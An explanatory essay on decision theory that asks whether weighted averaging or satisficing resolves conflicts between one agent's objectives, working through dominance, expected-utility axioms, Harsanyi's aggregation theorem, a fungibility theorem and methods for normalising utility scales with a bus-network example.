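# Why averaging utilities or settling for "good enough" may not resolve a conflict between an agent's objectives

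## What does it mean for one agent's objectives to conflict, and what would resolve the conflict?

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind agents' choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a company, a city council or a piece of software. Most agents care about more than one thing. A doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects, and a reservoir operator wants to generate power, keep fields irrigated and avoid floods. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) gives both examples and points out that most algorithms for decision-making agents optimise a single objective.

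An objective is one thing an agent cares about, together with a utility function that scores every outcome by how well it serves that objective. Objectives conflict when no available option scores best on all of them, so the agent needs some way to choose. One common remedy is averaging, in which the agent multiplies each objective's score by a fixed weight, adds the results and takes the option with the highest total. Another is satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that reaches a set threshold on each objective without searching for the best. A standing objection to both is that neither guarantees a best outcome or coherent choice. Whether that objection is right depends largely on what the remedy was meant to achieve.

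### A city and its buses

Suppose a city council can fund only one of three bus network plans. The planners score each plan for speed (how quickly passengers reach their destinations, including waiting time) and for coverage (how many residents live near a stop).

| Plan | Speed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A, express | 10 | 0 |
| B, local | 0 | 10 |
| C, mixed | 4 | 4 |

Human Transit's *Basics*, an introduction to transit planning, uses a fictional town with 18 buses to illustrate a dilemma that real planners face. If the planners put all 18 on the busiest roads, a bus is always coming soon and many people ride, but some districts have no service. If they run a route down every street, everyone lives near a stop, but the waits are so long that few people ride. Both networks cost the same to operate. When a reader objected that the only solution was a bigger budget, the planner Jarrett Walker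 replied that a city with more money still has a fixed budget. In *Purpose-driven public transport*, Walker treats the choice between patronage and coverage as a value judgment of the kind that voters elect officials to make.

An agent faces a conflict when no available option is best on every objective. Plan A is best on speed, plan B is best on coverage, and no plan is best on both. Conflict in this sense depends on the available options as much as on the objectives. If an engineer found a plan that scored (10, 10), the conflict would disappear, even though the council's objectives would be the same.

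Even when its objectives conflict, an agent can rule some options out. For example, it could rule out a fourth plan, D = (3, 4), because plan C matches D on coverage and beats it on speed. This means that C dominates D. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), a paper on training software agents with several goals, defines dominance for policies, which are rules for acting. Policy π₁ dominates policy π₂ if and only if Jᵢ(π₁) ≥ Jᵢ(π₂) for every objective i and their scores differ on at least one objective, where Jᵢ(π) is the expected score of policy π on objective i. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other available option dominates, which here are A, B and C.

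The council can reject D in favour of C without knowing how much coverage a point of speed is worth, because each comparison involves only one objective. This makes dominance very hard to dispute, but it also means that dominance cannot rank two options when each is better on a different objective. Moving from A to C loses six points of speed and gains four of coverage, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much coverage a point of speed is worth.

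### What the scores measure

The least informative utility scores record only how outcomes rank. Scores of 10, 4 and 0 then mean only "first, second, third", and 10, 9 and 0 would mean the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show that such scores can't usefully be averaged. A fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes scored 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats a gamble between outcomes scored 0 and 5, at 2.5. But changing the 5 to 10 keeps the same ranking of outcomes and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it the better gamble.

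So the scores have to measure how strongly one option is preferred to another, as well as which is preferred. The standard way to get such scores, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask about lotteries. On speed, plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 0. Plan C scores 4 because a council that cared only about speed would be indifferent between getting C for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. If the council needed a 90% chance of A before it would give up C, C would score 9.

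The choice of 0 and 10 as the ends of the scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every speed score by 4 and adding 1 gives the plans scores of 41, 17 and 1, but Plan C is still 40% of the way from B to A, and the council still accepts and refuses the same lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

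B's zero for speed therefore does not mean that its buses stand still, and ten points of speed need not be worth ten points of coverage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about two people. Both may rank three holidays in the same order and accept the same lotteries over them, even though one would be thrilled with the top holiday and the other considers it merely the least bad. The same is true of two objectives that an agent has scored separately, so the pair (4, 4) looks balanced only because of the units. Dominance holds under any such change of units, but a ranking by the sum of the two columns may not, unless the agent has a common scale, a way of saying how much of one objective equals a given amount of the other.

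### The expected utility agent

An expected utility agent has a single utility function and always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. This average is taken over the possible outcomes of a gamble, and is easily confused with averaging over objectives, which is a proposed remedy for conflict. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit this description exactly when they meet four conditions.

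- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A council that finds A neither better nor worse than B, and not equally good either, violates completeness.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as C, and C at least as high as B, also ranks A at least as high as B. A council whose preferences ran in a circle would pay a little to swap B for C, then C for A, then A for B, and would end up with B and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump.
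- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above C and C above B, then some lottery between A and B is exactly as good, to that agent, as C. Many people say that they would accept no risk of death for $10, yet they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.
- Independence: the agent's preference between two options does not change when someone mixes each of them with the same chance of a third. A council that prefers A to C also prefers a coin toss between A and B to a coin toss between C and B.

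Philosophers and economists dispute several of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty, which completeness requires. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1986) also denies that an agent's values always have a single ranking. The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous counterexample to independence. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so having both preferences violates independence. Yet people who have both often do not seem to be making a mistake.

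### Other menus, other times

The four conditions constrain what an agent prefers at one moment. To choose coherently, an agent must also behave sensibly when the set of options changes and when time passes.

Menu consistency means that adding or removing an unchosen option does not change which of the others the agent chooses. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives an example of a violation in which someone chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that crème caramel is also available. The council would do the same if it chose A over B, but switched to B once the planners added C. An expected utility agent cannot behave this way, as long as each plan's score does not depend on which other plans are available and the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule. If B scores highest of the three, it also scores higher than A, so the agent would have chosen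 B before C was added.

Not everyone accepts menu consistency as a test of rationality. Suppose a modest guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, he takes the medium one, but if the large slice is removed, he takes the small one. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them to the chooser's objectives, values or norms. One possible reply, which John Broome gives to a related puzzle about transitivity, is that any context that matters to the agent belongs in the description of the option, so "the medium slice" and "the largest slice left" are different options. This reply keeps menu consistency but concedes much of Sen's point, since one has to know what the guest cares about before applying the test. The difficulty is small for the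 buses, because the council has told us that it cares about speed and coverage, and plan A's scores on both stay the same when plan C is added.

An agent is consistent over time if it still wants to carry out its plan when the planned moment arrives. The economic literature on inconsistency over time goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). The usual illustration is Ulysses, who would most like to sail past the Sirens unbound and come home. He foresees that once he hears them sing he will want to stay on their island for good, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. This is wise given what he knows about himself, but he comes home humiliated. To get the outcome he ranked first, he only needed his later self to be willing to stick to the route.

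A council could have the same problem if it planned to run express buses for two years and then move them to local routes, but in the third year preferred to keep the express. This could happen even if the council had learned nothing new. Its preferences in each year, taken alone, may satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

### Four meanings of "resolve"

Someone who asks for a conflict to be resolved might want any of the following:

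1. a definite choice, so that the agent ends up with one option;
2. an undominated choice, so that no other available option was at least as good on every objective and better on one;
3. consistency across choices, from menu to menu and from one time to another, without cycles;
4. a reason for that choice over its rivals, which the agent could give to someone who favoured a different one.

An agent can have some of these without the others. If the council draws lots among A, B and C, it gets a definite and undominated choice, but it might well choose differently tomorrow, and it has no reason to give the residents for picking that plan over the other two. If it always takes the plan whose name comes first in the alphabet, it is consistent, but it would build D if D's name came first. Dominance gives the council an excellent reason to choose C over D, but it doesn't determine a choice among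 A, B and C.

In engineering, a definite choice is not always a good one. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, in which a piston had to be moved so that the clutch engaged both quickly and smoothly. The engineers in the earlier study combined both aims into a single reward and got acceptable results. Those in the later study tried several utility functions, and some of the resulting policies were superior to the original ones. Engineers could not have known this from the earlier result alone.

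The demand that an agent give a reason for its choice is the least mathematical of the four and perhaps the easiest to forget. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase, and an owner who asks why it did not swerve. If the robot combines all its objectives into one score, it can only explain that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. If it keeps its objectives separate, it can explain that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then argue that the robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, or that so small a risk may have been worth taking. In the case of the buses, Human Transit holds that there is "no technical answer" and that a city's choice will depend on its values, so planners cannot calculate the reason, if there is one, from the map.

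### What it would be for the remedies to fail

The claim under examination is that an agent has no guarantee of a best outcome or of coherent choice if it maximises a weighted average of its objectives, or if it accepts any option that is good enough on each of them.

The claim that averaging or satisficing may not produce the best outcome is only interesting if "not best" means that the agent takes a dominated option, or one that is worse than another by some further standard the agent itself accepts. If it meant "not best on every objective", every method would fail, not just averaging and satisficing, because in a conflict, by definition, no option is best on every objective.

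A critic of averaging might be making any of four objections. The first is that the highest total can belong to a dominated plan. The second is that the agent passes over a compromise, such as C, that it would favour on reflection. The third is incoherence, meaning that the agent's choices run in cycles, change with the menu or are inconsistent over time. The fourth is that the agent cannot justify its weights, and so has no reason beyond them to choose A over C. Evidence for one of these objections is not evidence for the others. For example, an agent that cannot justify its weights could still make perfectly consistent choices.

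Satisficing may not even produce a definite choice. If the threshold is 5 on both objectives, none of the four plans passes. If it is 3, both C and D pass, although C dominates D, so a critic may ask what stops the agent from taking the worse plan. The charge of incoherence also has a precise form here, because Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, models Simon's idea by weakening a consistency condition on what an agent chooses when its menu shrinks. A critic who wants a reason for the choice can object that "it was good enough" may explain why the council accepted D, but hardly why it chose D over C.

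## When does averaging give coherent choice?

An agent that averages with fixed weights on fixed scales is an expected utility agent, so averaging does not by itself make choice incoherent. Suppose the council gives speed a weight of 0.7 and coverage a weight of 0.3. Plan A then has a total of 7, B has 3, C has 4 and D has 3.3. These totals are a utility function, and they work for gambles too. A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 on each objective, so its weighted total is 5. Averaging the totals of A and B, 7 and 3, also gives 5.

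The council always gets the same result whether it applies its weights before or after it averages over the coin. In symbols, E[w₁u₁ + w₂u₂] = w₁E[u₁] + w₂E[u₂], where E is the probability-weighted average and u₁ and u₂ are the two scores. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2010), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, put this more abstractly by noting that utility functions of this kind form a linear space, so a fixed weighted sum of them is another function of the same kind.

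The council's preferences therefore meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Its preferences never form a cycle, it doesn't switch between A and B when the planners add C (given a fixed rule for ties), and it wants the same things in the third year as in the first. It also won't choose a dominated plan as long as both weights are above zero, because C's total is then always higher than D's. If speed had a weight of zero, C and D would tie and the council might build D.

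All of this requires the scales to stay fixed. If the planners rescaled each column to run from 0 to 10 whenever a plan was added or withdrawn, a point of coverage would be worth different amounts on different menus, and the council would in effect have changed its weights.

But averaging isn't the only coherent method. A council could multiply each plan's speed by its coverage, which gives C a score of 16 and A and B a score of 0, and then maximise the expected value of that product. The product is also a single utility function, so the council would be just as coherent. An advocate of averaging therefore needs a reason other than coherence for adding speed and coverage instead of multiplying them.

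### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave one answer in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem is about a society and its members, and philosophers have mostly discussed it as an argument for utilitarianism, but the mathematics is the same if objectives take the place of people. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, similarly aggregates the values that one person holds at different times of life.

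For a single agent with several objectives, the premises are as follows.

- Each objective has scores of the lottery-based kind, so an agent that cared about nothing else would maximise that objective's expected score.
- The agent's overall preferences also meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.
- If one lottery has at least as high an expected score as another on every objective, it is at least as good overall. If it also has a higher expected score on some objective, it is better overall.

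The last premise, which economists call ex-ante Pareto, applies dominance to expected scores, before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. These premises imply that the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of its objectives' scores, with every weight above zero. Strictly, the function is affine (Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*), so it can also include a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

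*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the result using an example in which fruit is divided between two people. To apply the same argument to the buses, we add a hopeless network Z, which scores (0, 0), and an ideal network T, which scores (10, 10). The council need not be able to build either, but it must have preferences about them. We set the overall utility of Z to 0 and that of T to 1, and call the overall utility of plan A w and that of plan B v. The overall utility of plan C then follows in three steps.

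1. A network that scored (4, 0) would be exactly as good on speed as a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of Z. Coverage is zero either way. By ex-ante Pareto the network and the lottery are equally good overall, so the network's overall utility is 0.4w. By the same reasoning, a network that scored (0, 4) would have an overall utility of 0.4v.
2. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives C on heads and Z on tails, and the other gives the (4, 0) network on heads and the (0, 4) network on tails. Both have an expected score of 2 on each objective, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good.
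3. The overall utility of a coin toss is the average of the overall utilities of its two results. Half of C's utility plus half of Z's, which is zero, must therefore equal half of 0.4w plus half of 0.4v. So C's overall utility is 0.4w + 0.4v.

The result does not depend on the value four. Any plan with speed s and coverage c has an overall utility of (s/10)w + (c/10)v, which is a weighted sum.

The last step relies on independence to value the coin toss by the values of its parts. Under independence, the council can swap the (4, 0) network for an equally good lottery over A and Z without changing how good the whole coin toss is. After the swap, only the chances of A, B and Z remain, and these combine by multiplication and addition. This is why Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the additive form mainly to expected utility theory and, through it, to the laws of probability.

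According to Harsanyi's theorem, any formula that isn't a weighted sum must violate at least one of the theorem's premises. The council that multiplies speed by coverage is an example. Suppose it multiplies the two scores of each outcome and then takes the expected value. A coin toss between A and B is worth 0, because each plan scores 0 on one objective, and C is worth 16. This council meets all four conditions, but it violates ex-ante Pareto by preferring C to the coin toss, which has higher expected scores on both objectives. Suppose instead that it works out the expected scores first and then multiplies them. The coin toss is now worth 25 and C is still worth 16, so the council prefers the coin toss, as ex-ante Pareto requires. But A and B are each worth 0, and independence requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either, so the council violates independence.

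Critics have therefore challenged the premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers who accept dominance for outcomes that are certain but reject it for lotteries, and others who reject independence. The familiar objection to independence is about fairness. A parent with one sweet and two children may think it better to toss a coin than to hand the sweet to either child, even though neither child has a better claim. This is a serious objection to treating society as an expected utility agent, but it has much less force for a single agent's objectives, because nobody wrongs an objective by denying it a chance. For a single agent, ex-ante Pareto looks like the more vulnerable premise.

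### Mixing plans by chance

Harsanyi assumed that the agent's overall preferences are already coherent, which may not be true of an agent torn between its objectives. In *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Nisan (2013) sets out a result that drops this assumption, and credits it to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. Nisan objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents who meet its four conditions but offers no guidance to anyone else. If someone would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur, every utility function recommends some choice they don't want to make, and the theorem gives them no reason to adopt one anyway.

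The theorem replaces the assumption about preferences with the assumption that the agent can choose between policies at random. Formally, for any two policies p and q and any probability α, some available policy must score α·vᵢ(p) + (1 − α)·vᵢ(q) on every objective i, where vᵢ(p) is the expected score of p on that objective. The council can meet this requirement by drawing lots. Every undominated policy then maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. So if a policy maximises no such sum, another available policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The would-be dinosaur therefore has a reason to change if they have underlying values they want more of.

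In the bus example, a fair coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (5, 5), which dominates C at (4, 4). A council that cared only about speed would prefer the coin toss to C, and so would one that cared only about coverage. C is therefore undominated when the council must pick a plan outright, but not when it may draw lots. An agent might still insist on C, since the coin toss never produces a network that scores (5, 5).

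*Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013), Nisan's companion post, covers any finite number of objectives. With two objectives, the proof can be drawn on a graph with expected speed on the horizontal axis and expected coverage on the vertical axis. Each policy is a point on this graph.

1. Because the agent can mix any two policies, every point on the straight line between two available points is also available. The available points therefore form a convex region, one without dents or holes. For plans A, B and C it is the triangle with those three corners.
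2. Choose an undominated point p and shade everything above it, to its right, or both. Any shaded point other than p would dominate p if it were available. So the region and the shaded corner meet only at p.
3. When two convex shapes meet only in this way, there is a straight line through p with one shape on each side. Mathematicians call this the separating hyperplane theorem.
4. The line cannot slope upwards to the right, because it would then cut through the shaded corner. It must fall to the right, lie flat or stand upright. Its equation is therefore w₁ × speed + w₂ × coverage = k, with neither weight negative and at least one above zero.
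5. In the shaded corner, the weighted sum is k or more. In the available region, on the other side of the line, it is k or less. Since p lies on the line, its sum is exactly k, which is the highest available.

At the point (5, 5), the separating line is speed + coverage = 10, which runs through A and B, so the weights are equal. At A, a corner of the triangle, many separating lines are possible, and any weights that favour speed at least as much as coverage make A a best choice. In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, a later post about groups of players, Diffractor recommends learning this proof because it lets you work backwards from an outcome to each player's weight.

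The proof does not cover an infinite list of objectives, and it does not show that an undominated policy exists. One does exist if the set of available scores is bounded and includes its boundary. Several policies can also tie for the highest sum. With equal weights, A, B and the coin toss all total 10, so an averaging council has no reason to toss the coin rather than build A.

A commenter on the post raised a more basic doubt about whether a higher expected score on every objective is always an improvement. Suppose someone's objectives are food and water, and the number of days they survive is roughly the smaller of the two amounts. They can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. If they maximize a weighted average of the two amounts, then whatever the fixed weights, they take 1,000 units of one and die after a day, although 100 of each would have kept them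 alive for about a hundred days. A coin toss between food and water gives 500 units of each in expectation, which is more of both than the 100 of each, but they die after a day however the coin lands.

The reply in the discussion was that food and water don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the agent wants to maximise the expected score of each objective whenever nothing else is at stake. But someone with three units of water and no food would rather have three units of food for certain than a 50% chance of seven, even though the gamble has the higher expected amount.

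That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means the theorem applies to fewer cases. Food and water are both means to survival, so survival belongs on the list of objectives in their place. One participant ended up "pretty sure" that what people ordinarily count as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's total happiness, also fail the condition. The council faces the same question. If fast buses are worth little to a town where hardly anyone can reach a stop, then speed and coverage are partly like food and water, and the council needs to rebuild the scores before averaging them.

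### One menu or many

Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports averaging. Each undominated policy maximises some weighted sum, but the weights may differ from menu to menu, while an agent that averages uses the same weights on every menu. So a rule that always picks an undominated option need not be equivalent to any single average.

Suppose that the council always chooses the undominated lottery whose expected speed and coverage are equal. When the plans are A and B, it tosses a fair coin and gets (5, 5), a choice that fits equal weights. If a faster express plan E, which scores (15, 0), replaces A, the council chooses a 40% chance of E and a 60% chance of B, for expected scores of (6, 6). The separating line through that point is 2 × speed + 3 × coverage = 30, so the weights that fit this choice are 2 for speed and 3 for coverage. With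 those weights the council would have chosen B outright over A, and with equal weights it would choose E outright over B, so no single pair of weights fits both choices.

Nisan replied that the agent should choose a policy for all its menus at once, before it knows which of them it will face. This requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each menu. If the two menus are equally likely, the rule of equal scores has expected scores of (5.5, 5.5), the average of (5, 5) and (6, 6). The council could do better by building B when the alternative is A and, when the alternative is E, choosing E with a probability of 80% and B otherwise. The results on the two menus are (0, 10) and (12, 2), which average to (6, 6). This policy gets its speed from the menu where more speed requires giving up less coverage, and it maximises the same weighted sum, with weights of 2 and 3, on both menus. A rule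 can therefore pick an undominated option from every menu and still be a poor policy overall.

Wei Dai replied that different priors lead to different weights. In the example, if E has only a 20% chance of being available, a council that still wants equal expected scores overall should always take E when it can and draw lots between A and B otherwise. That policy fits equal weights rather than weights of 2 and 3. So the weights depend on what the council expects to be offered as well as on how much it cares about speed and coverage. Nisan conceded a version of this in an addendum to the post. A policy that is undominated under the agent's present beliefs may have been dominated under its earlier ones, and it isn't clear which beliefs the agent should use. One participant suggested assigning probabilities to the priors themselves, but the agent would then have to choose those probabilities.

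Wei Dai also objected that the agent learns the weights too late to use them. If it must first find an acceptable policy by some other method and then read the weights off the separating line, it has already made its decision, and maximising the weighted sum only selects the same policy again. The two eventually agreed that this was part of their disagreement. An agent's policy may maximise a weighted sum even if the agent never calculates one.

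Nisan seems to be right that choosing an undominated option from each menu is not enough, and Wei Dai seems to be right that this is not a sufficient reason to make decisions by averaging. But fixed weights have another advantage. Nisan's argument assumes that the agent can commit in advance to a policy, and an agent with fixed weights has less need to do so. Suppose the council that wants equal scores tosses its coin and the coin lands on A. The council now faces A for certain, at (10, 0), and by its own rule it would rather toss again. It can carry out its plan only if something binds it to the result. A council with equal fixed weights doesn't need to be bound, because it rates A as highly as the coin toss and is content to start building.

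### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem determines which weights are right. In the derivation of Harsanyi's result, w was the overall utility of plan A, so the weight on speed came from a preference the council already had. If the council doesn't yet know how A compares with a lottery between the ideal network and the hopeless one, the theorem cannot help it find out. The fungibility theorem starts from an undominated policy and yields weights that fit it, but the triangle of bus plans has undominated policies all the way from A to B.

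Harsanyi stated his theorem for one fixed set of preferences, so the weights could change if the scores did. Mongin reports that Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the result as an argument for utilitarianism, and responds with a stronger version that covers many possible sets of scores at once. In a related result that Danan and colleagues describe, a plan's overall score must depend only on its scores for the separate objectives, whatever those scores are, and the same weights then apply throughout. But a rule can meet this requirement by always weighting speed at 0.7 or by always weighting it at 0.3. Two councils that followed these different rules would both choose coherently, but one would build A and the other would build B.

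Pettigrew faces the same gap when he aggregates a single person's values over time. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, and police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she expects the job to change her values to suit it. Pettigrew argues that she should use a weighted average of her present and future values. He must still determine how much her future values should count, and he devotes the second part of his book to setting the weights.

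## Where do the weights and the common scale come from?

An average depends on its units as well as its weights. Suppose the council weights speed and coverage equally, and a planner reports coverage out of 100 instead of out of 10. Plan A still scores (10, 0), but plan B now scores (0, 100) and plan C scores (4, 40), so B has by far the highest average. If the planner had rescaled speed instead, A would have won. The winner depends on the choice of units, even though nobody has learned anything new about the buses or changed their mind about what matters. A council that cared only about coverage would rank the plans, and lotteries over them, the same way on either scale.

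Multiplying an objective's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, because w × 10u = 10w × u. So choosing the weights and choosing the common scale are one problem, and "equal weights" is not a neutral starting point. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, points out that such numbers need an explanation. If someone says that saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte, we don't know what they mean until they add, for example, that saving ten people just like Edward would be as good as saving 37 just like Charlotte. Comparisons between two different standards of value are harder to explain, and Riedener names several philosophers who doubt that they mean anything.

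The council could explain its weights by a trade it is willing to make. If it would be equally happy to gain two points of speed or three points of coverage, the weights on speed and coverage must be in the ratio 3 to 2. In Harsanyi's theorem, the weights come from preferences like this one. But a council torn between its objectives may not have such a preference, so economists and philosophers have looked for other ways to get a common scale.

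### Stretching each objective from 0 to 1

One common fix, which economists call the zero-one rule, is to rescale every objective so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. An option with score u gets (u − worst) ÷ (best − worst). The rescaled scores are the same whether the planner reports coverage out of 10 or out of 100.

The rule doesn't specify which options to consider when identifying the worst and the best. The philosopher Ted Lockhart, who proposed a version for people unsure which moral theory is true, considered only the options in the situation at hand. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, an article on putting separate utility functions on one scale, calls this kind of method "narrow" and one that considers all the decisions the agent might face "broad".

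Here is a narrow method at work. The council has three new plans, P, Q and R, and gives the stretched objectives equal weight. Then the planners add a fourth plan, S. (The zero point is arbitrary, so S's score of −14 only means that its coverage is much worse than R's.)

| Plan | Speed, coverage | Total without S | Total with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 2) | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
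| Q | (6, 6) | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| S | (5, −14) | not available | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

Adding S makes the council switch from Q to P, even though P and Q both dominate S and the council would never build it. Q's four-point lead over P in coverage was worth 4/6, or 0.67, when coverage ran from 0 to 6, but it is worth only 4/20, or 0.2, now that S has extended the range to −14 to 6. P's four-point lead in speed is worth 0.4 in both cases. An official who wanted P could therefore get it chosen by having a very bad plan added to the options.

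Narrow methods also can't account for a decision mattering more for one objective than for another. The council would be indifferent between (10, 5) and (0, 5.1) because each plan is best on one objective and so gets one full point, which means an advantage of 0.1 in coverage would count as much as an advantage of 10 in speed.

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that such a method can even lead to a plan that is worse by every standard the agent has. For example, an agent might find two moral theories equally likely and weight each by its probability. They are about to read an argument that will raise the probability of one theory to 60%, but they don't know which. If the argument favours the first theory, they will have to choose between an act that scores (5, 1) on the two theories and one that scores (4, 4). If it favours the second, they will have to choose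 between (1, 5) and (4, 4).

With only two options, stretching gives the better one 1 and the worse one 0 on each theory. The lopsided act therefore scores 0.6 against 0.4 for (4, 4), and they choose it whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument favours it, so their policy has an expected score on that theory of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing (4, 4) would have scored 4. The scores are the same if the second theory is true.

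The council could instead fix the scale once, over all possible outcomes. Adding S would then change nothing, because the range already allows for plans as bad as S. The council would in effect be averaging with fixed weights, so its choices would be coherent. But someone still has to decide how far the range extends. If the speed scale is ten points long, Q beats P when the coverage scale is shorter than ten points and loses when it is longer. So when the council decides how bad coverage could possibly get, it also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much coverage matters.

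Pettigrew illustrates the problem with two people. Michael keeps imagining more horrible ways for a life to go. Each new worst outcome is scored 0, which raises the score of everything above it, including his utility for a lemon ice cream. Kimmy imagines ever more wonderful outcomes, and her utility for everything else falls. Pettigrew grants that people who have lived through a calamity may report their well-being in roughly this way. He finds it much less plausible that imagining a new worst outcome changes how much anyone actually values an ice cream.

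Some objectives have no best or worst possible outcome. Gustafsson notes that if the objective is total happiness, some possible outcome always has more of it, so no outcome can score 1. He also considers taking the range from every plan that was available at some starting point. This avoids the bad result in his example, but the agent's choice then depends on options it can no longer reach, and it's hard to see why that starting point should still matter.

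The broad method in *Statistical normalization methods* uses the average range over all the menus an agent might face, weighted by the agent's "fundamental prior", the probabilities it held before any evidence. The article concedes that people will often have little idea where an option falls on this scale, and defends the method as a standard of correct choice, not a procedure to follow. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone ought to do now depends on the probabilities they started with. Wei Dai had a similar worry about the fungibility theorem, whose weights also vary with the prior.

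### Equalising the variances

The zero-one rule uses only the two ends of each scale, which is a weakness even if everyone agrees where the ends are. In an example from *Statistical normalization methods*, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. On the absolutist theory, acts are either permissible or forbidden, with little in between, so lying takes her from the top of the scale to the bottom. On the utilitarian scale, her family's lives make up a minute fraction of the range. Under the zero-one rule, she should not lie, even if she gave absolutism a probability of only 0.000001%.

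The article's preferred fix is to give every objective the same variance. An objective's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of that. Dividing every score by its objective's standard deviation gives each objective a variance of 1. Compared with the zero-one rule, this gives less influence to an objective that puts most options at one extreme or the other, and more to one that puts most of them in the middle.

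One argument for this method uses geometry to define equal influence. An objective that gave every option the same score would have no influence on the choice. With two options, we can plot each objective as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the two options. Objectives with no influence then lie on the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. An objective at (−4, 1) is further from the diagonal than one at (3, 4), and has more influence on the choice. An objective's distance from the diagonal is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so we can give objectives equal influence by rescaling them to have the same standard deviation.

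This argument assumes that distance means straight-line distance. If distance instead means the largest gap on any single option, the same reasoning supports the zero-one rule. If it means the sum of the gaps, the reasoning supports equalising the average distance from the median. The article's second argument is based on how much a tiny increase in a theory's weight would improve the agent's decisions by that theory's own standards. Making this improvement equal for every theory again requires equal variances. The article tentatively prefers variance because the most natural version of each argument favours it.

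Even if the council equalises variances within the menu, adding an irrelevant plan can still reverse its ranking of P and Q. If the council divides each column by its standard deviation, Q beats P by 3.87 to 3.24 when the plans are P, Q and R. Once the planners add S, P beats Q by 3.07 to 2.48. Gustafsson points out that even a duplicate of an existing option can change the variance. Range is more robust in this respect, because a duplicate doesn't change it.

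It is also unclear why an agent's objectives should have equal influence. The article considers the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if a decision matters little according to a theory, we should represent the theory that way. The objection seems at least as strong for one agent's objectives. A footnote suggests that a government could use the method to give equal consideration to people's well-being and the environment. But a council that cares far more about coverage than about speed has no reason to give them equal influence. Normalising gives the council a unit for each objective, but the council must still decide how much each unit should count.

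### One person before and after a change of values

Pettigrew needs a common scale for Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job. He has her present self score police work 3 and conservation 5, while the officer she would become scores police work 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay the same. With equal weights on her present and future selves, police work averages 6.5 and conservation averages 5, so she should join the police. But the officer's scores would represent her values just as well if they were all halved. Police work would then average 4, and Aneri should choose conservation.

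Aneri could compare her two selves by imagining herself in each position, a method Harsanyi proposed for comparing different people. She would ask whether she'd rather be her present self in one job or her future self in another. Pettigrew thinks this is difficult in exactly the cases where people most need it. He has spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, and isn't sure he can judge whether losing his job now would be worse than being a parent whose child loses their job.

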